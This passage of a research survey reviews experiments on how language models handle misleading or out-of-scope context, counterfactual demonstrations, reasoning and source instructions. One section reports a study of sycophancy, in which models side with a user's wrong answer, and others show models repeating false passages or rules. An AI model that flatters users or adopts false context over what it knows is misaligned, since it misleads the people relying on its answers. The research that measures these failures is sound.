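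### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, with DeepSeek-V3, which does not. The two models share a base model but had different further training. The study paired each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of questions people typed into a search engine, with a correct, an incorrect or a distracting passage.

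R1 and V3 had almost identical results. With correct passages, R1's response contained the right answer 70 percent of the time and V3's 69 percent. With incorrect passages, both gave the passage's wrong answer 78 percent of the time. With distracting passages, R1 replied that it didn't know in 94 percent of cases and V3 in 93 percent. With 100 questions, each percentage point represents one question, so the experiment could easily miss an effect as small as the 3.4 points in the persuasion study.

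Marjanović and colleagues count the 78 percent as faithfulness to the user's text. In this report's terms, it is high context-following and low resistance, and R1's reasoning changed neither.

In one example, the question was where you cross the Arctic Circle in Norway, and the false passage gave the answer as Oslo. R1's reasoning included the facts that Oslo lies near 60 degrees north and the Arctic Circle at about 66, and it named the Saltfjellet mountains as the area of the real crossing. R1 still answered "Oslo", reasoning that the question was based on the passage.

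The researchers also gave R1 demonstrations with the wrong labels. Each prompt contained 32 short texts labelled positive or negative, followed by a new text to classify, with no other instruction. The table shows how often R1 gave the label that matched the new text's real sentiment.

| Demonstrations with the wrong label | Accuracy | Average reasoning length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 |
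| 25% | 94% | 769 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 |

A few wrong labels in the demonstrations did not mislead R1, but it followed the reversed pattern once most of the labels were wrong. Its reasoning was longest at 75 percent wrong labels, where the demonstrations mostly contradicted the real sentiment but didn't agree with each other. In one such case, the reasoning suggested that the label depended on whether the text contained an even number of "e"s.

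When every label is reversed, 6 percent accuracy is arguably a success, because the prompt contains no instruction that the labels should describe sentiment. The researchers did not run this test on V3, so the results show how a reasoning model handles bad demonstrations but not whether reasoning helped or hurt.

### Better recall of stored facts

Reasoning might help a model resist misleading context by helping it recall what it knows. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning helps recall, but not whether it improves resistance. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B two sets of factual questions without any supplied text, with thinking on and off. Most questions required only one fact. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of a given number of answers would be correct.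 Thinking raised that chance for every model on both sets, and sometimes nearly doubled it.

Further tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash identified two reasons why thinking improved accuracy. First, the extra computation helped on its own. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 percent with thinking off to 26.2 percent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the other. Second, the content of the reasoning helped. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as a list with thinking off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

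That recalling facts helps a model resist misleading context is an inference, because these experiments contained no misleading context. The inference fits the persuasion results, where thinking may have brought up facts that counted against the persuader's argument. It fits R1's answer about the Arctic Circle poorly, because R1 recalled the relevant facts and still followed the passage.

If a list of related facts in the prompt makes a true answer easier to recall, a false passage might make a false answer easier to produce. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar pattern in the model's own reasoning. The final answer was more likely to be wrong when the reasoning contained false facts.

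If this explanation is right, better recall could make a model worse at following context. A model that more readily recalls that Roger Waters was in Pink Floyd might be less likely to accept a passage that puts him in another band. The comparison of R1 with V3 shows no such effect, since both followed 78 percent of the false passages. But one comparison on 100 questions is weak evidence. The effect is still possible, and nobody in these studies has properly measured it.

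### Reasoning that reinforces a first answer

Long reasoning might instead make a model more confident in the first answer it considers. Zhao, Hooi and Ng varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models, again on questions without supplied text (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, 2025). More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, and in several models it increased the share of wrong answers. In GPT-5 mini, that share rose by more than 15 percentage points on one set of questions when reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens.

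Most of the new errors came from answering more often. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, 95 percent of its new wrong answers on the same set were on questions it had previously declined to answer. This matters for knowledge conflicts because abstaining is often best when the evidence has the wrong scope, and longer reasoning could lead a model to give a confident wrong answer instead.

The evidence for entrenchment itself is weaker. The researchers read reasoning from gpt-oss-20b and found cases in which a tentative guess turned into a firm claim, supported by invented details. In one, "maybe in 2005" became "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. They also report that in incorrect responses, the final wrong answer first appeared 45.7 percent of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2 percent at high effort. But the reasoning was more than eight times as long at high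 effort, so the wrong answer still appeared after more text than at low effort.

This study is compatible with *Thinking to Recall* because it compares short reasoning with long reasoning, while *Thinking to Recall* compares thinking with no thinking. Zhao and colleagues note that switching thinking on can still help, but that the benefit of additional reasoning levels off.

None of these experiments shows that reasoning entrenches a belief taken from misleading context. If reasoning does entrench a model's beliefs, the effect would depend on which belief comes first. A model that first recalls Paris would become more resistant to a passage about London, while one that starts from the passage would become more attached to it. The larger falls in *Thinking in a Crowd* fit the second case, since the note came before the question, but they also fit careful reasoning from a false premise.

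### No rule for choosing between sources

Asking a model to reason doesn't specify which source it should answer from. R1 had the facts to answer the Arctic Circle question either way, and it answered "Oslo" because it interpreted the question as being about the passage. That was the right answer if the user wanted to know what the passage said, but more reasoning could not have established whether the user wanted that.

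Pradhan and Goley provide some indirect support for the inference that this missing rule causes the mixed results. They added three instructions to their group conversations. The first was to think carefully and critically evaluate all sources. It changed the influence of the impossible statistics by no more than 0.08 in every model, and in some it slightly increased that influence. The most specific instruction was to run a list of checks, including whether the reported precision was consistent with the sample size, and to give less weight to any source that failed. It lowered the influence of the impossible statistics by 0.39 in Opus 4.5 and by 0.22 in GPT-5.4.

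The researchers describe the result as blanket skepticism because the specific instruction also lowered the influence of valid statistics. That description is too harsh for these two models. The influence of valid statistics fell by 0.18 in Opus 4.5 and by only 0.04 in GPT-5.4, and in both models the influence of impossible statistics fell by more. The gap between the two also widened in Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, but only because valid statistics gained influence. The influence of impossible statistics stayed about the same in Haiku 4.5 and rose by 0.12 in Qwen3-32B. For some models, then, an instruction that said what to look for reduced the influence of impossible statistics, while a general request for careful thought did not.

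A direct test would turn thinking on and off under the opposite instructions that Minder and colleagues use, to follow the context or to ignore it, and score the answers by pair accuracy. If the main problem is that prompts lack a rule for whether to use the context, thinking should help more once the prompt includes one of these instructions.

### Attention drawn away from instructions

Adding such a rule to the prompt helps only if the model still follows it after reasoning. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Fails* that step-by-step prompting often made models worse at following instructions. They used two sets of prompts with checkable requirements, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. On the simpler set, accuracy fell in all but one of the models they prompted to reason. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 75.2 to 59.0 percent.

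Reasoning helped with some requirements, such as producing a valid data format or using a rare letter a set number of times. It hurt when the model focused on the content and neglected a simple rule, or added an explanation that the instruction had ruled out. The researchers also measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token as it generates the next one. When models reasoned first, they gave less attention to the words that stated the requirements while writing their answers. This drop may have contributed to the errors, but the researchers did not test that by restoring the attention and checking whether the errors went away.

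Trained thinking and prompted reasoning both lowered the accuracy of strong models only slightly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.6 to 90.2 percent on the simpler set with either one. V3 fell from 85.2 to 84.3 percent with prompted reasoning, and R1, which is trained to reason, scored 83.3. The largest losses came from smaller or older models, so the strength of the model may matter more than the type of reasoning.

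None of the requirements concerned whether the model should rely on a passage or on its parametric knowledge. Compliance with an instruction such as "Ignore the context in answering the query" might suffer in the same way, particularly if the model discusses that context for hundreds of tokens in its reasoning, but these experiments did not test this.

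## Experiments that change the examples in the prompt

Unlike a request for reasoning, worked examples can show which source the answer should come from. If a prompt contains several false passages, each followed by an answer that repeats the falsehood, the next answer should presumably come from its passage too. This also makes examples risky, since a model can pick up a pattern it shouldn't follow.

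### Counterfactual and factual demonstrations

The strongest results in favor of demonstrations come from *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023). Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022) and a small chat version of Llama 2, using only questions each model could answer without a passage. Like Longpre and colleagues, they replaced the name that answered the question in each passage with another name and counted the new name as the right answer.

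Some prompts had no demonstrations, and others had up to 16. The demonstrations in a prompt were either all factual or all counterfactual, and were chosen for their similarity to the test question. The table gives the memorization ratio in percent, so lower numbers mean the model followed the context more often. The reworded prompts present the passage as someone's opinion and add an instruction to read it.

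| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5, plain prompt | GPT-3.5, reworded prompt | Llama 2, plain prompt | Llama 2, reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 9.1 | 44.6 | 15.1 |
| Factual | 53.3 | 29.3 | 41.1 | 27.5 |
| Counterfactual | 7.0 | 3.0 | 8.4 | 5.2 |

With the plain prompt, counterfactual demonstrations raised the share of GPT-3.5's responses that contained the substitute from 59.0 percent with no demonstrations to 86.9 percent. Factual demonstrations lowered it to 43.3 percent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that factual demonstrations let the model answer correctly without reading the passage. If a demonstration's passage names Paris and its answer is "Paris", the answer could have come from either the passage or memory.

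Factual demonstrations did help in a second task, where the models had to name the relation between two entities in a sentence. The researchers had placed familiar entities in sentences that described a different relation. Factual demonstrations lowered the memorization ratio from 22.5 to 20.6 percent in GPT-3.5 and from 81.6 to 69.4 percent in Llama 2. Counterfactual demonstrations lowered it more, to 14.8 and 16.2 percent respectively.

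On the first task, Zhou and colleagues also measured how often the response matched the substitute exactly, with no extra words. By that measure, factual demonstrations improved GPT-3.5 from 6.2 to 35.1 percent, even though fewer of its responses contained the substitute. The examples had taught the model to give short answers, so this measure alone would have hidden the decline.

In this experiment, the passage's answer always counted as correct, and Zhou and colleagues say they assumed that the context was reliable. They also checked whether counterfactual demonstrations did harm when the passages were true, and found that GPT-3.5 answered correctly 93.6 percent of the time with them and 92.1 percent without demonstrations. But a model that copied every passage would have done very well on both tests, so neither shows how the demonstrations affected resistance to misleading passages.

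Changing the examples may also help less today, because most of the newer models in Jeripity Venkata's test already followed a contradicting sentence almost every time.

### Asking for Bob's opinion

The rewording in the table's second and fourth columns is a separate remedy. Zhou and colleagues attributed each passage to a narrator called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". In the London example, the prompt would say that Bob said the capital of France is London, then ask what the capital of France is in Bob's opinion.

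Without demonstrations or an added instruction, asking for the opinion of a person named Bob lowered GPT-3.5's memorization ratio from 35.2 to 11.0 percent. Adding "based on the given text" to the question lowered it only to 16.6 percent. For example, one passage about the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show was edited to name Bosco as the performer. GPT-3.5 answered "Lady Gaga" both to the plain question and when asked to answer based on the text, but it answered "Bosco" when asked about Bob's opinion.

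Much of this gain probably comes from asking a different question. A model can answer that Bob thinks London is the capital of France without contradicting what it learned in training. The rewording therefore helps a teacher who wants to know what a pupil wrote, but not a traveller who wants to know the actual capital.

### Demonstrations of a false rule

FakeContext-Bench, the test set by Li and colleagues, uses examples much like the counterfactual demonstrations above, but here a model that follows them is marked wrong. It has 700 false theories, 100 each in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, statistics, history and computer science. The researchers adapted 200 of them from online pseudoscience and invented the other 500 in the same style. Each theory appears in five versions with different numbers, names or wording, making 3,500 items.

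The "motion force" item is the personal law of mechanics that illustrated the Reality Rate earlier. For an object of mass $m$ that goes from velocity $v_i$ to $v_f$ in time $t$, the false law and the real one are:

$$F_{\text{false}} = \frac{m v_f}{t} \qquad\qquad F_{\text{real}} = \frac{m (v_f - v_i)}{t}$$

The table shows the question and the three demonstrations, which all give the false law's answer.

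| | Mass | Velocity | Time | False law | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 2 kg | 10 to 15 m/s | 5 s | 6 N | 2 N |
| Demonstration 2 | 3 kg | 4 to 12 m/s | 6 s | 6 N | 4 N |
| Demonstration 3 | 5 kg | 7 to 14 m/s | 2 s | 35 N | 17.5 N |
| Question | 4 kg | 12 to 18 m/s | 3 s | 24 N | 8 N |

The two laws agree only for an object that starts from rest. A model with basic knowledge of physics could reject the false law because it implies a net force even on an object whose velocity never changes. But the three demonstrations are consistent with each other, so the arithmetic looks correct.

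A program scores the responses. If only one of the two expected answers appears in a response, the program counts that one, and if neither appears, it labels the response "other". If both appear, it picks the one that comes later in the concluding sentence (one with a word such as "therefore") or, if there is no such sentence, in the last three sentences. Li and colleagues checked 100 responses that contained both answers against human judgment. The program agreed on all 43 that people read as following the false rule, but on only 47 of the 54 that people read as correct. Since it always picks one of the two answers, it must have counted the other seven as following the rule. This error makes models look slightly less resistant to the false rule than they are, though it affects only responses that contain both answers.

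### What the demonstrations contribute

To find out which part of the prompt does the damage, Li and colleagues removed parts of it for the Qwen3 base models, which have had no post-training. Removing the user's statement of the theory raised the Reality Rate by an average of 7.53 points. Removing the demonstrations raised it by 29.83 points, and removing both raised it by 43.82. The demonstrations are therefore the main source of the error. (The researchers also traced part of the effect to neurons in the models' late layers.)

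Four of these models started with Reality Rates between 24 and 28 percent, so a gain of 43.82 points brings them only to about 70 percent. Roughly three in ten of the answers that matched either rule still matched the false one, even though the prompt no longer contained it. Some of these may be ordinary mistakes, such as forgetting to subtract the initial velocity. Unlike the lure rate, the Reality Rate includes questions that a model would get wrong anyway, so it overstates how often the false rule changed the answer.

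Li and colleagues also report that larger models do worse, though their results more safely support the conclusion that size did not help. The Reality Rate fell only from 27.58 percent for the smallest Qwen3 base model (0.6 billion parameters) to 24.12 percent for the 14-billion one, and the 4- and 8-billion models scored almost the same as the smallest. The lack of improvement is notable because accuracy on an ordinary test of learning rules from examples rose from 44.85 to 72.25 percent between the smallest model and the 14-billion one.

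The researchers then tested six chat models. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct answer | Follows the false rule | Other | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.57 | 40.43 | 10.00 | 55.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.31 | 49.71 | 9.97 | 44.78 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.17 | 53.23 | 7.60 | 42.39 |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.37 | 54.51 | 8.11 | 40.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.40 | 56.54 | 10.06 | 37.13 |
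| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.86 | 81.94 | 5.20 | 13.56 |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly less than half the time. Models this capable are unlikely to have failed because they didn't know textbook science. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the fewest answers in the "other" column, which suggests that it worked out the false rule accurately and applied it.

### Whether the user wants the rule applied

Someone who supplies a rule and three worked examples may just want the rule applied to a fourth case. If so, 24 is a helpful answer, and the benchmark penalizes models for giving it.

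The wording of the motion force item gives this objection some support. The user says that every moving object has a motion force "which is its actual average net force", and then asks for the object's "actual average net force". Read literally, the user has defined that phrase to mean the result of the false law. The prompt also ends with "Answer:", after three examples that each consist of a bare number, so little in the format prompts the model to explain that the law is wrong.

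Other parts of the wording count against it. The user introduces the law as "a theory I developed to describe real-world physical systems" and asks about "a real object". That makes the law a claim about the world rather than a private convention. The answer "24" would make a user who believes this false law more confident in it. An engineer who asked a colleague this question would expect the colleague to mention the mistake.

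On balance, 8 is the better single answer, but the best reply would give both numbers and explain the difference. The score for such a reply would depend on which number the scoring program counted as the model's answer. Some of the gap between 55.08 and 13.56 percent may reflect how the models interpret such requests rather than how well they can tell a false rule from a true one. The low scores are still a concern for anyone whose users paste in their own mistaken examples.

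### Examples that show resistance

Every demonstration in FakeContext-Bench supports the false rule, so the benchmark does not test demonstrations as a remedy. A corrective demonstration would state a different false theory, ask a question about the real world and answer it from real science. Li and colleagues built similar examples, but used them to retrain models rather than as prompts.

The closest test of corrective examples is a side result in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026, a different team from Chen, Zhang and Choi). The researchers mainly tested a method that edits a model's internal activity to control sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. In their prompts, the user names a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks what the model thinks. For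 comparison, they also tried demonstrations, some showing a model resisting the user's opinion and others showing honest agreement.

Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the best demonstration setting for each lowered sycophancy by an average of 13.4 points. This sizeable gain depends on picking the best setting after seeing the results, and that setting was hard to predict. On one dataset, Gemma 2 sided with the user 74.4 percent of the time without demonstrations, 43.9 percent with three demonstrations of one kind, and 74.4 percent again with eight of the same kind. On that dataset, every setting made Llama 3.1 more sycophantic except one kind of demonstration, which lowered the rate by only 2.5 points.

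The baselines also vary between tests. On another dataset, Qwen2.5 sided with the user 81.9 percent of the time without demonstrations. In the tests of the other methods, the same model on the same dataset did so only 43.1 percent of the time before any intervention. Demonstrations lowered the rate to between 20.7 and 44.0 percent, which is a large drop from the first baseline but a smaller drop or none from the second. The experiment shows that such examples can increase resistance, but it is a poor guide to how much they will help in a new case.

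### One bad example among several

A developer who collects demonstrations by hand or draws them automatically from a database will sometimes include a wrong one. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) measured how much a single wrong demonstration harms the performance of four small models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families.

In one task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to infer which from the examples. The prompt might show 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, and then ask for 6 ? 3. The third example uses subtraction, which would give 3, while the other three use addition, which would give 9. In the other task, the model learns the meaning of invented words from examples, one of which translates a color word wrongly.

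One corrupted example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points, and by 58 points in the worst case. The loss persisted with eight examples, seven of them correct. It also varied with the position of the corrupted example, although every example carried equal weight as evidence.

When the corrupted example turned a right answer into a wrong one in the arithmetic task, Qwen3-4B's new answer followed the corrupted rule 81 percent of the time. A model that picked at random between the two wrong operations would do this about half the time, so the models' errors were not just random.

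These failures occurred even though the prompts told the models to think step by step and the Qwen3 models had their thinking mode switched on. Jiao and colleagues ran no comparison without reasoning, so the reasoning may have helped somewhat. They also capped each response at 2,048 tokens, which could have cut some of the longer reasoning short.

The researchers could detect both the correct and the corrupted rule in the models' early and middle layers, but a preference for one of them emerged only near the final layer. Disabling a few attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) improved accuracy on corrupted prompts by up to 11 percent in relative terms, though by less than 2 percent in Qwen3-4B.

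The models could not know the meaning of the question mark in advance, so the conflict here is within the context, not between the context and parametric knowledge. That may be why one bad example did so much harm. DeepSeek-R1, which could use its own understanding of the texts it classified, lost little accuracy when a quarter of its labels were wrong. R1 is also a far larger model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

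### Hand-written reasoning examples

Demonstrations can also include worked reasoning for the model to imitate. This helped GPT-3.5 Turbo detect conflicts in 2023, but newer results on ordinary mathematics suggest that models trained to reason may no longer need such examples.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Mathstral, a model specialized in mathematical reasoning, solved 83.8 percent of the problems when given only the problem, but at most 74.2 percent when the prompt included human-written solutions as examples. Qwen2.5 dropped less, from 88.6 percent to 87.6 at best. Llama 3.1, which has no special training in reasoning, improved from 67.3 percent to as much as 80.3 with examples, but did slightly better, at 81.4, with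 "Let's think step by step" and no examples.

Pushkin and colleagues attribute the losses to the distraction of imitating an unfamiliar style while solving the problem. Their results with other examples support this explanation. When the examples were solutions each model had written itself after a step-by-step prompt, Mathstral reached 85.5 percent and Qwen2.5 reached 91.6 percent.

The same study shows that a change in output format can be mistaken for better reasoning. With one human-written example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0 percent when a program searched its output for an answer in the dataset's format. With 16 examples, it scored 81.1 percent. But when the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer as a number, the same solutions scored 86.9 and 84.5 percent, respectively. The extra examples had led the model to use the expected format but slightly lowered the share of problems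 it solved. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) similarly found that, for stronger models, eight worked examples usually did no better than none and mainly aligned the output format.

Examples still help with other tasks. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples improved most results in text classification, especially for smaller models and subjective labels. Qwen3-8B gained 16.63 points on one such task when it answered without written reasoning, though its score for sorting questions by type fell by about 4 percent. None of these tests included misleading context, but their results are a reason to check that reasoning examples help a given model before using them against knowledge conflicts.

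### A direction without a condition

Counterfactual demonstrations work because they all point the same way, and this is also their limit. Consider two policies that a model might infer from them. Policy $A$ is to take the passage's answer every time. Policy $B$ is to take it only under some condition, for example when the passage covers the year in the question, and otherwise to answer from memory or abstain. If every demonstration $D$ meets that condition, both policies predict the demonstrated answers equally well, so $P(D \mid A) = P(D \mid B)$ and Bayes' rule gives

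$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The demonstrations are evidence against a policy of always answering from memory, but they don't change the odds between policies $A$ and $B$. Language models may not reason this way, but no learner could tell $A$ and $B$ apart from those examples alone, whether it saw one or sixteen.

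Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much harm such a push toward the context does when the context is wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) suggests how large the harm could be, based on a different technique, AdaCAD. AdaCAD compares a model's predictions with and without the context, and pushes the answer further toward the context the more the two differ. On questions that the model could answer correctly unaided, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer for 70 percent of the wrong contexts, compared with 20 percent for the same kind of reading without the push. The size of the difference doesn't show which prediction is wrong, so the push was strongest where it did the most harm. Demonstrations work differently and may do less harm, but anyone who uses counterfactual ones should test for the same problem.

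Demonstrations can teach a model a more selective policy if the prompt contains a visible clue to when the policy applies. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 113 news questions, 50 of which the supplied documents did not answer. The clue was whether the document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to say "I don't know" if it didn't. Three demonstrations taught GPT-3.5 when to abstain, raising its accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 30.6 to 73.5 percent, and it still got all the answerable ones right. Llama 2, the weaker model, mostly learned to abstain more often. Its accuracy rose from 14.3 to 69.4 percent on the unanswerable questions but fell from 88.7 to 56.5 percent on the answerable ones.

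The same approach could work for out-of-scope context, with some examples in which the dates match and others in which they don't. The "Lima" and "Mali" examples of Minder and colleagues apply it to instructions, keeping the passage the same and changing only the instruction. (They later compared ten demonstrations with fine-tuning.) But if a model overlooks the clue that distinguishes the examples, a mixed set will seem contradictory, and Jiao and colleagues found that small models handle contradictory examples badly.

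A single false passage is the hardest case, because the prompt may contain no clue that it is false. Demonstrations could show the model answering from its training instead of the passage, but whether that is wise depends on how reliably it recalls the particular fact. *Don't Pick a Winner* notes that models are reliable on well-known subjects and unreliable on obscure ones. An example in which the model correctly answers "Paris" despite a false passage is no evidence that it can also recall Nebraska's minimum wage in 1997.

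## Experiments that change the instructions

An instruction can state which source a model should answer from, whereas a request to reason doesn't specify the source and demonstrations leave the model to infer it. Some instructions apply to every question, such as "answer only from the documents". Others depend on a condition, such as whether a passage covers the right year or looks false, and the model still has to judge whether that condition holds.

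### Matched passages for each question

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of such a rule, using the test set that also supplied the lure rate and the Nebraska wage example. The set contains 959 multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on a date, a place or which of several namesakes is meant. Each question has a correct passage, a false one and an out-of-scope one. The false passage is the correct passage with only the answer changed, and it supports the same wrong option as the out-of-scope passage. The last option is always "Insufficient information".

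Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered each question with a single letter, so they could not write out any reasoning. The researchers also switched off the thinking mode of the Qwen3 models. The basic prompt gave no guidance on how to use the passages. The table shows lure rates in percent. The last two columns cover only questions that a model also answered correctly when given the correct passage alone. This restriction excludes almost no questions.

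| Model | Out-of-scope passage alone | False passage alone | False passage after the correct one | False passage before the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3 | 63.7 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.4 | 70.9 | 0.4 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.6 | 85.4 | 3.3 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.1 | 77.8 | 5.6 | 30.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.4 | 77.9 | 5.9 | 35.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72.8 | 76.7 | 7.2 | 30.3 |
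| Average | 29.3 | 75.4 | 3.9 | 38.1 |

On average, false passages misled the models far more often than out-of-scope ones. OLMo 2 is an outlier, with nearly the same rate for both. Without it, out-of-scope passages misled the models 20.6 percent of the time on average.

These rates overstate how easily models are misled about answers they really know, because some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Without a passage, the models answered only 47.9 percent of the questions correctly. To check for guessing, Wang and colleagues took 200 questions, rearranged the options twice and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all three arrangements. This left about 62 percent of the correct answers. On the remaining questions, the lure rate fell from 27.7 to 18.4 percent for out-of-scope passages and from 71.1 to 55.3 percent for false ones.

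Lure rates also varied with the kind of question. False passages about minimum wages had lure rates of about 99 percent, compared with 37.3 percent for questions about places in SituatedQA, an older test set. Few models are likely to recall a particular state's 1990s minimum wage with any confidence. Out-of-scope passages misled models most often when two people or places shared a name (73.6 percent of the time).

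### Adding the correct passage

When the prompt also contained the correct passage, the lure rate for out-of-scope passages fell to 0.9 percent. The two passages don't contradict each other, so a model only has to pick the one that matches the question.

The lure rate for false passages fell to an average of 21.0 percent, but it depended heavily on the order of the passages. It was 3.9 percent when the correct passage came first and 38.1 percent when the false one did. The two passages are identical except for the answer, so their wording does not show which is right. The models had, however, answered all of these questions correctly without help.

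Both passages came after the question and options, so the first passage was also nearest the question, and its advantage could come from being first or from being close to the question. In tests by Xie and colleagues, PaLM 2 instead favored the second passage. A developer can't easily exploit the effect, because putting the correct passage in the better position requires knowing which passage is correct.

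### Noticing that a passage doesn't apply

A model might accept an out-of-scope passage because it overlooks the wrong date or place. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues showed the models 200 questions with one passage at a time. They asked whether the passage concerned the same entity, time and place as the question, and told the models to ignore whether it was true. The models recognised every correct passage and 96 percent of the false ones as applicable, but they identified only 62.4 percent of the out-of-scope passages as not applicable, even though every such passage named its date, place or entity.

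Models varied widely on this test. Gemma 3 12B identified 194 of the 200 out-of-scope passages, while Llama 3.1 8B identified 65 and responded that it could not determine the answer for another 47.

When the models had judged a passage not applicable, they still chose the lure on 20.3 percent of the questions they could answer unaided. OLMo 2 accounts for much of that figure, choosing the lure on 38 of 61 such questions, while the other five models average about 12 percent. The judgement and the answer came from separate requests, so a model may have detected the mismatch when asked about it directly but not when answering the question.

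### An instruction to use only applicable evidence

The researchers then repeated the main experiment with the instruction described earlier, which limits the model to evidence about the exact case in the question and forbids corrections from outside knowledge. The table shows the percentage of each response without and with the instruction. In the remaining responses, the model chose another wrong option.

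| Passages in the prompt | What the instruction asks for | Correct | Lure | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct answer | 98.7 → 91.3 | 0.6 → 3.1 | 0.2 → 0.8 |
| Out-of-scope | Abstention | 56.8 → 7.0 | 29.3 → 15.1 | 12.2 → 77.9 |
| False | Lure | 17.9 → 13.9 | 75.4 → 69.4 | 6.4 → 13.2 |
| Correct and out-of-scope | Correct answer | 98.8 → 93.8 | 0.9 → 1.9 | 0.0 → 2.0 |
| Correct and false | Abstention | 77.1 → 42.3 | 21.0 → 12.6 | 1.7 → 44.5 |

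With an out-of-scope passage alone, the instruction roughly halved the lure rate, but correct answers almost disappeared. Following the instruction should have this effect, because a model that may use only the supplied evidence should abstain when that evidence is about another year, even if it knows the fact. Apart from OLMo 2, the models abstained 87.7 percent of the time, and their average lure rate fell from 20.6 to 5.5 percent. OLMo 2 still chose the lure on 62.6 percent of the questions.

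Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. Counting every wrong option, the instruction improves the average score when

$$0.070 - 0.152c > 0.568 - 0.310c$$

which requires $c$ to be slightly more than 3. In other words, a wrong answer has to do more than three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That may be true of a drug dose but probably not of a quiz question. The calculation also favors the original prompt, because it covers only questions that the models could answer unaided. When a model doesn't know the answer, abstaining costs much less.

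The models also abstained selectively. Under the instruction, they abstained 77.9 percent of the time with an out-of-scope passage, 13.2 percent with a false one and 0.8 percent with a correct one. In the recognition test, Llama 3.1 8B identified the mismatch on only 32 of the 85 questions that it could answer unaided, but with the instruction, it abstained on 93.7 percent of all the questions it could answer unaided. The recognition test may therefore understate how well models can detect a mismatch when the task calls for checking.

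The loss of accuracy with the correct passage is harder to justify, since the instruction called for the correct answer in that case. Excessive caution explains little of the loss, because abstentions rose by 0.6 points while wrong answers rose by 6.8. Most of the loss came from the two smaller Qwen3 models, which fell to 77.9 and 81.3 percent correct. The instruction changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which part caused the errors.

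With a false passage alone, the average lure rate fell slightly, but in Gemma 3 12B it rose from 77.9 to 93.5 percent. Gemma was also the best at recognising out-of-scope passages. Following the instructions closely protected it from passages about the wrong year but also made it more vulnerable to false claims about the right year.

Compliance varied most when a correct and a false passage contradicted each other. The models were instructed to abstain on these questions, and Gemma 3 12B did so on 99.4 percent of them, but Qwen3-32B on only 7.2 percent. Larger models weren't always more compliant, since the smaller Qwen3-8B abstained on 92.0 percent.

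### Answering only from retrieved passages

A stricter and more common rule is to answer only from the retrieved text and to say so when that text is not enough. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested such a rule with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that received three passages with each question. The system instruction was to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to reply "Not enough information".

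When all three passages were true but irrelevant, the model abstained in all 147 runs. But it answered 83.7 percent of the same questions correctly when it received no passages and was told to use its own knowledge, compared with 77.6 percent when it received untampered retrieved passages. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with the retrieved ones, which didn't contain the answer.

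The model followed the instruction as written, so the low accuracy reflects the developer's choice of rule. That rule suits a company that wants answers only from its own policies but is a poor fit for a general assistant. The 147 runs cover only 37 distinct questions and one small model, so a result that held in every run is weaker evidence than it sounds. The result is consistent with the previous experiment, where Llama 3.1 8B, from the same model family, abstained on nearly all the questions with out-of-scope passages.

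Fasolino also altered the retrieved passages, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. The paper counts the model as fooled if it answered correctly with the original passages but not with the altered ones. The model was fooled in 35.7 percent of cases with one altered passage, 54.0 percent with two and 72.0 percent with three.

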